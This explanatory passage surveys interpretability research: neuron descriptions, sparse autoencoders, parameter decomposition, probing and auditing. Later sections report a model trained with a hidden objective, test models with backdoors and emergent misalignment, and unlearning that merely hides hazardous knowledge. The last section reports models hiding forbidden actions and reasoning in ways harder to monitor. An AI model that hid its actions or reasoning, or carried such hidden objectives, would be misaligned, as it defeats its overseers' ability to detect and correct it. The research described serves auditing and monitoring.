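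The agents also used the descriptions to write new texts, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Texts written from a description that missed the trigger would be unlikely to do this, but the test can't reveal a second trigger that the description leaves out.

Neurons in other models have done less well. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a language model designed to have few active neurons. A judge using descriptions of 100 of its neurons classified texts with an accuracy of 0.866 (chance is 0.5). This was 43 per cent better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) made a small automated comparison on an image model and found SAE latents substantially more interpretable than neurons, which averaged 2.24 on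 a scale from 1 to 4. The descriptions in these studies came from top examples or generated images, not from agents running experiments, so the scores may reflect the limits of the labelling method as much as those of the neurons.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron's output is simpler than its input. Whatever makes the neuron fire, it adds one fixed vector, w, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so only the strength and sign of its contribution change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, therefore studies neurons by what they contribute to the model's output.

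One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. It would look polysemantic to someone who considered only the topics of the two questions. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention the name. The gate is open only when this neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w, and someone who read w itself would get the wrong meaning.

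Shone and Dunlap turn a vector into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives one matrix for each layer, which is used to estimate the words that a vector there will promote. The J-lens includes the average effect of later layers, whereas Bricken and colleagues' calculation for the Arabic-script latent skipped any later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the average can be unreliable because some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, and they present an improved version.

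Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers the common objection that neurons in different layers can't be compared because each layer has its own coordinates.

A third objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone examining them can therefore still follow how the model recalls it.

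A neuron that fires in several unrelated situations can easily meet the 1 per cent figure, because the figure counts only unrelated concepts added at the same moment. A readout in words could also miss neurons that mainly affect attention, like the SAE latents that Liu and Deng found to change which tokens the model attends to.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

The non-profit research lab Transluce argued for neurons before Goodfire did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace which neurons contribute to an output. They found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE latents, and the circuit for one task had about 100 neurons. But researchers at Transluce also say that good descriptions of neurons were not enough to explain complex behaviour.

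In the three-neuron network that computes x², each neuron has a short, perfectly accurate description, but none of the descriptions includes squaring, because the squaring comes from how the next matrix combines the neurons' outputs. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups of neurons without specifying beforehand what they should do. A group is necessary if switching it off substantially changes the model's prediction. It is sufficient if keeping it and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserves the prediction. In one case, six neurons plus four that are always on could replace all the MLP neurons in six layers with little change to the prediction. For many prompts the search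 found no such group, either because it missed one or because the computation isn't concentrated in a few neurons.

The choice of texts is another worry. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used, since safety researchers mostly want to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post lists cases that could be harder: patterns the model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts that later training has emphasised, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also proposes the standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description of a Colorado neuron could be accurate on web text and still fail that standard, because the word "Colorado" is already in the text.

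Neurons clearly exist in the network, but they may be the wrong size to use as units. If later layers use a combination of neurons as one variable, a list of neurons is like the list of animal properties in Bushnaq's example, which is complete but makes a simple lookup seem to depend on many variables. Neurons are also found only in the MLPs, so they can't serve as units for the attention blocks.

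Neurons need labels as much as latents do. The best descriptions so far come from agents that run experiments, and these cost far more than one-shot labels. But a lab would have to label a model's neurons only once, whereas every new SAE has a new dictionary of latents to label.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition assumes instead that a network's real parts are in its weights but don't line up with neurons. A network doesn't use all its weights on every input. The part of a weight matrix that responds to a particular direction contributes nothing when that direction is absent from the current activation. The method looks for pieces of the weights that the network uses together, so that a few pieces are enough for any one input.

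The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each component was a complete set of weights, and the components added up to the network's own weights. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed, and trained the components so that the few largest contributors could reproduce the output. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but each component took up as much memory as the entire network, so the method couldn't be used on large models. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used smaller components and tested them with random ablations.

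In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a language model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Given an activation x, subcomponent c measures how far x extends along v_c and writes that amount along u_c, adding (v_c · x)u_c to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The remainder, Δ, makes the pieces sum exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps it small. Related subcomponents can be grouped into larger components, although Bushnaq and colleagues rarely found this necessary.

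A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, g, for every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that it doesn't. Training penalises high importance, so that few subcomponents count as needed. It also tests the estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by some number m between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 can therefore be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. The model's output should hardly change, whatever the combination of multipliers.

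Trying every combination would take far too long, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones. This search is the "adversarial" part. A final penalty on how often subcomponents are active favours splitting them into simpler ones.

The requirement that any combination should work rules out some of the false solutions that an SAE can learn. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional activation, and every input lies along one of the three directions from the triangle example, d₁, d₂ and d₃. One possible solution has three subcomponents, each of which reads and writes along one of these directions, with only one marked as important for each input. For the input d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), the second subcomponent returns exactly d₂. But if the first is also on, the output becomes (−1, 0.87), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. With all three on, it is 1.5d₂.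 So this solution fails despite being very sparse. Two subcomponents that copy one coordinate each would pass, and they describe what the matrix actually does.

### How faithful is the result?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD is closer to the network's computation than a transcoder, because its parts are pieces of the actual weights and have to hold up when many combinations of them are ablated. The second reason matters more, since a matrix can be divided in infinitely many ways into pieces that add up to it.

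The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, roughly 500 times smaller than the one Tigges and colleagues studied. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices, and an average of 205 are needed for each token. The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. Its last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

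| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

A small increase in loss can evidently correspond to a lot of lost learning. The 2.9 per cent increase that Tigges and colleagues call modest would raise this model's loss to about 2.79, between the second and third rows. The same percentage could correspond to a quite different amount of lost learning in their much larger model, but on its own it is not very reassuring.

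For comparison, when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced one layer of GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. VPD did about as well or better when it replaced every layer, but in a tiny model. It also needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, although it performed better when the test objective differed from the training one.

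The results of the adversarial test were less reassuring. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations severely damage the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but this leaves them with no clear way to tell a faithful decomposition from an unfaithful one.

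VPD didn't use more subcomponents when given up to eight times as much capacity (from half to four times the number in the main run), whereas transcoders kept splitting their latents as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that VPD avoids one of the main problems that cast doubt on SAE latents, and the researchers saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed.

The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than all its active subcomponents combined, including those in attention. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because there are so few MLP subcomponents and partly because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. This evidence is tentative and not independent, since the count comes from one small model and Linsefors helped to develop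 VPD.

Parameter decomposition makes the question of what the true units are more precise, but doesn't settle it. A true part would be as simple as possible, necessary on some inputs, and removable on the rest, alone or with any combination of the other parts unnecessary there. Each condition involves a choice, such as how to measure simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their choices are the best. They also note that the approach assumes a real network has definite mechanisms.

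Subcomponents still have to be labelled. In tests where a language model had to find the intruder among a set of texts, they did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. Unlike neurons, subcomponents can cover attention, and most of those the researchers examined there span several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Many subcomponents are easy to describe, including one in an attention block that activates on the word "it" and another that activates on coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". But two others tend to activate just after the first token of a text, regardless of the words, and the automated labelling seems to have missed this because it looked for a shared topic rather than a shared position. Automated labelling has had the same problem with other units.

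## Can features be useful without being the true ones?

Nobody has shown that latents, neurons or subcomponents are the units a language model computes with. Some of the researchers who raised doubts about this now judge components by a different standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". Its co-authors include Chughtai, who had argued that activation space interpretability may be doomed, and Smith, who had questioned the strong feature hypothesis.

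The team now works directly on problems it considers critical to advanced AI going well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real aim. On this view, a latent that helps catch misuse is worth having even if the model's later layers don't use it, and a simpler method that catches more misuse is better.

A misleading component may stop working when conditions change. Suppose someone uses a latent for "red square" to detect red things. In the test data, 95 per cent of red things are square, so the latent finds 95 per cent of them. On new data where only 20 per cent are square, it finds 20 per cent, and nothing in the first test indicated that the rate would drop.

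A feature that the model itself uses can still be a poor detector. If the later layers responded only to red squares, "red square" would be the true feature, but it would miss red things that aren't square. A detector has to track what its user wants to detect. Whether the model uses the extracted feature matters when the user wants to predict or explain the model's behaviour.

### Probes built from latents

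Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if SAEs improve our understanding of networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. Few such tests existed at the time. One used SAE latents to find and remove bias in a classifier. Another found that holding latents at fixed values was worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge of bioweapons.

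They chose probing, and collected 113 datasets that each ask a yes-or-no question about a text. Examples include whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. An ordinary probe learns to answer from the activation at the last token. An SAE probe uses only the latents that differ most between the two groups of training examples:

difference for latent i = |average of zᵢ on "yes" examples − average of zᵢ on "no" examples|

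The researchers kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those alone. They compared it with five standard baseline classifiers that used the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, but they could make the right pattern easier to find. A probe on the raw activation has to learn thousands of weights, and with only a handful of examples it may fit accidents of the sample. A probe on 16 well-chosen latents has far fewer weights to learn, which reduces this risk.

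To test whether this helps in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone choosing among methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation examples, then measured it on separate test examples. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

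| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of having SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC slightly lower |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced data | "Yes" examples from 5 to 95 per cent | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong answers in the training data | Up to half of them flipped | No meaningful improvement |
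| Changed test texts | 8 datasets, with 300 altered test examples each | Often worse than logistic regression |

Adding an option can lower the average because a method sometimes does best on the validation examples by luck. In the last two conditions, the validation examples would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The last row is the most relevant to the worry about changing conditions. The altered examples included texts in another language and questions about cartoon characters instead of historical figures. If the SAE had isolated the variables that the model uses for these concepts, we might have expected its probes to handle such changes better than logistic regression. They did worse, although logistic regression is not meant to find the model's own features.

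Labels explained some of the failures. For three of the altered tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, the top latent was labelled as mentions of living rooms and the bottom one as materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on one about logical entailment. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to require all eight latents.

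SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, but dictionary size made little difference. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most SAEs have too few active latents, though extra active latents may also help simply by preserving more of the activation.

SAEs at first seemed useful for some related jobs, such as finding faulty datasets and detecting properties spread over several tokens, but the baselines did about as well once the researchers improved them. The study is good evidence that people who already have labelled examples should start with an ordinary probe. It is weaker evidence about whether latents are true features, because a model may have no single feature for a human category such as front-page headlines.

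Other comparisons from 2025 gave similar results. Google DeepMind's team found that SAE probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, especially prompts unlike the training examples. In AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs lagged behind simple supervised methods at detecting concepts and behind plain prompting at steering a model's output. Part of the steering gap came from relying on the wrong kind of label. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later showed that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose latents by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them.

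### Searching for things nobody has listed

SAEs should be more useful when nobody has defined a target. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), again including Smith and Nanda, used SAEs to explore large collections of text. They passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents. This produces a list of the concepts in each document, which has to be computed only once.

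To compare two collections, they calculated how often each latent was active in both and looked at the largest differences. They first tried this on collections with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. A language model rated how well the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same thing, 0.5 for something related and 0 for something unrelated. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones of writing. Many matches were indirect. For text in an "organized" tone, for example, the top latent was labelled as transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

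For real comparisons, the researchers wrote new labels for the top 200 latents and had a language model turn them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checked every document for each hypothesised property. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave visibly structured answers to coding problems 19 points more often when its instructions said it was being evaluated.

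The baselines were language models that read pairs of documents, proposed differences, and then summarised or clustered the proposals. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences. They also required fewer tokens of language model use:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, then summary | Language model, then clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent models against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
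| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini with and without a note about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the SAE's record of each document can be reused, while the baselines must reread the responses for every comparison.

The same records can show which concepts tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues scored pairs of latents with normalised pointwise mutual information:

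NPMI = log [p(both) / (p(first) × p(second))] / −log p(both)

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 if the two latents are independent and 1 if they occur only together. For example, two latents that are active in the same 1 per cent of documents get log(0.01/0.0001) / −log 0.01 = 1. The researchers removed pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are obvious.

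In one test, ten artificial texts were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE method found these combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. Applying the SAE method to real training data for the Tulu 3 models led to the unexpected finding that mathematics prompts in a particular format made the model add "I hope it is correct".

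None of this requires the latents to be true features of the model under study. The latents come from Llama, so they can't be the variables that Grok-4 uses, yet they revealed something about its behavior. Wrong labels do limited harm because a later step checks each hypothesis against the documents. Missing latents are a more serious problem. About 4,000 of the 65,536 had no available label, possibly because the company that released the SAE had removed many harmful features, and a safety researcher might miss exactly those. The method also leaves a lot to read, since 65,536 latents form more than 2 billion pairs.

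### Leads for an auditor

Auditing is also a search for something unknown. The misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour.

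An auditor can use a latent as a lead without trusting it much, because a wrong lead only wastes some time. If a latent about flaws in reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, the auditor has a reason to search for documents on the subject or ask the model different questions.

The dictionary does need to contain relevant features. Bricken and colleagues later built automated auditing agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the target model's own data and failed without it. This probably explains why SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help in the newer audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A developer can train an SAE on its model's training data, but an outside auditor often can't get that data.

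Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons help with safety tasks. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the texts that activate them, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. Neither method requires labelled examples or additional training.

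The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That makes them most useful before anyone has collected examples, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which often can't be done with latents from two separate SAEs. The test models had known problems. Some had backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt causes bad behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. A third group had gone through subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated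 output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had.

A last case study concerned unlearning, or training a model to lose specified knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that should have lost hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some apparently did so with a mechanism like a backdoor, which disrupts the model's answers when the topic comes up. A model that hides the knowledge can score as low on a test as one that has lost it, but an attacker may be able to recover what is hidden. Researchers working on unlearning therefore have to find the parts of the model that store the knowledge, not just a component that correlates with the topic.

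### What different tasks require

These tasks differ in whether they need a correct label, a component that the model itself uses, both or neither.

| Task | Correct label? | Component the model uses? | How a mistake becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts, given labelled examples | No | No | Errors on new examples |
| Finding differences between collections of text | Roughly | No | The documents don't show the difference |
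| Finding leads in an audit | Roughly | No | The lead goes nowhere |
| Detecting something without labelled examples | Yes | No | Errors, once somebody collects examples |
| Steering | Yes, for the output | It must affect the output | The generated text is wrong |
| Removing knowledge | No | Yes | Somebody recovers the knowledge |
| Explaining why a model misbehaved | Yes | Yes | Removing the supposed cause changes nothing |
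| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Yes | Yes | The prediction fails, perhaps after harm |

A steering direction may work through a parallel pathway like the one described earlier. In that case it is still useful for changing the model's output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model usually produces that output.

The pragmatic position is strongest in the first three rows, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It is weaker in the later rows, because a proxy task for predicting behaviour has to resemble situations that haven't happened yet, and researchers can only test the changes they think of. Proxy tasks also need random baselines like those described earlier.

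### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move, described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

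Reading a model's output may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason the team sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations directly.

Another reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

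The team's new priorities make the question of true features less central to its plans, but it still matters. Finding the cause of an incident belongs near the bottom of the table, where both the label and the component matter. Investigators can sometimes avoid relying on either by confirming the cause with other evidence, as when they traced the unexpected Russian reply to mismatched training data. A monitor's output about unspoken reasoning is harder to confirm, for the same reason that a verbaliser's descriptions of a model's thinking are.
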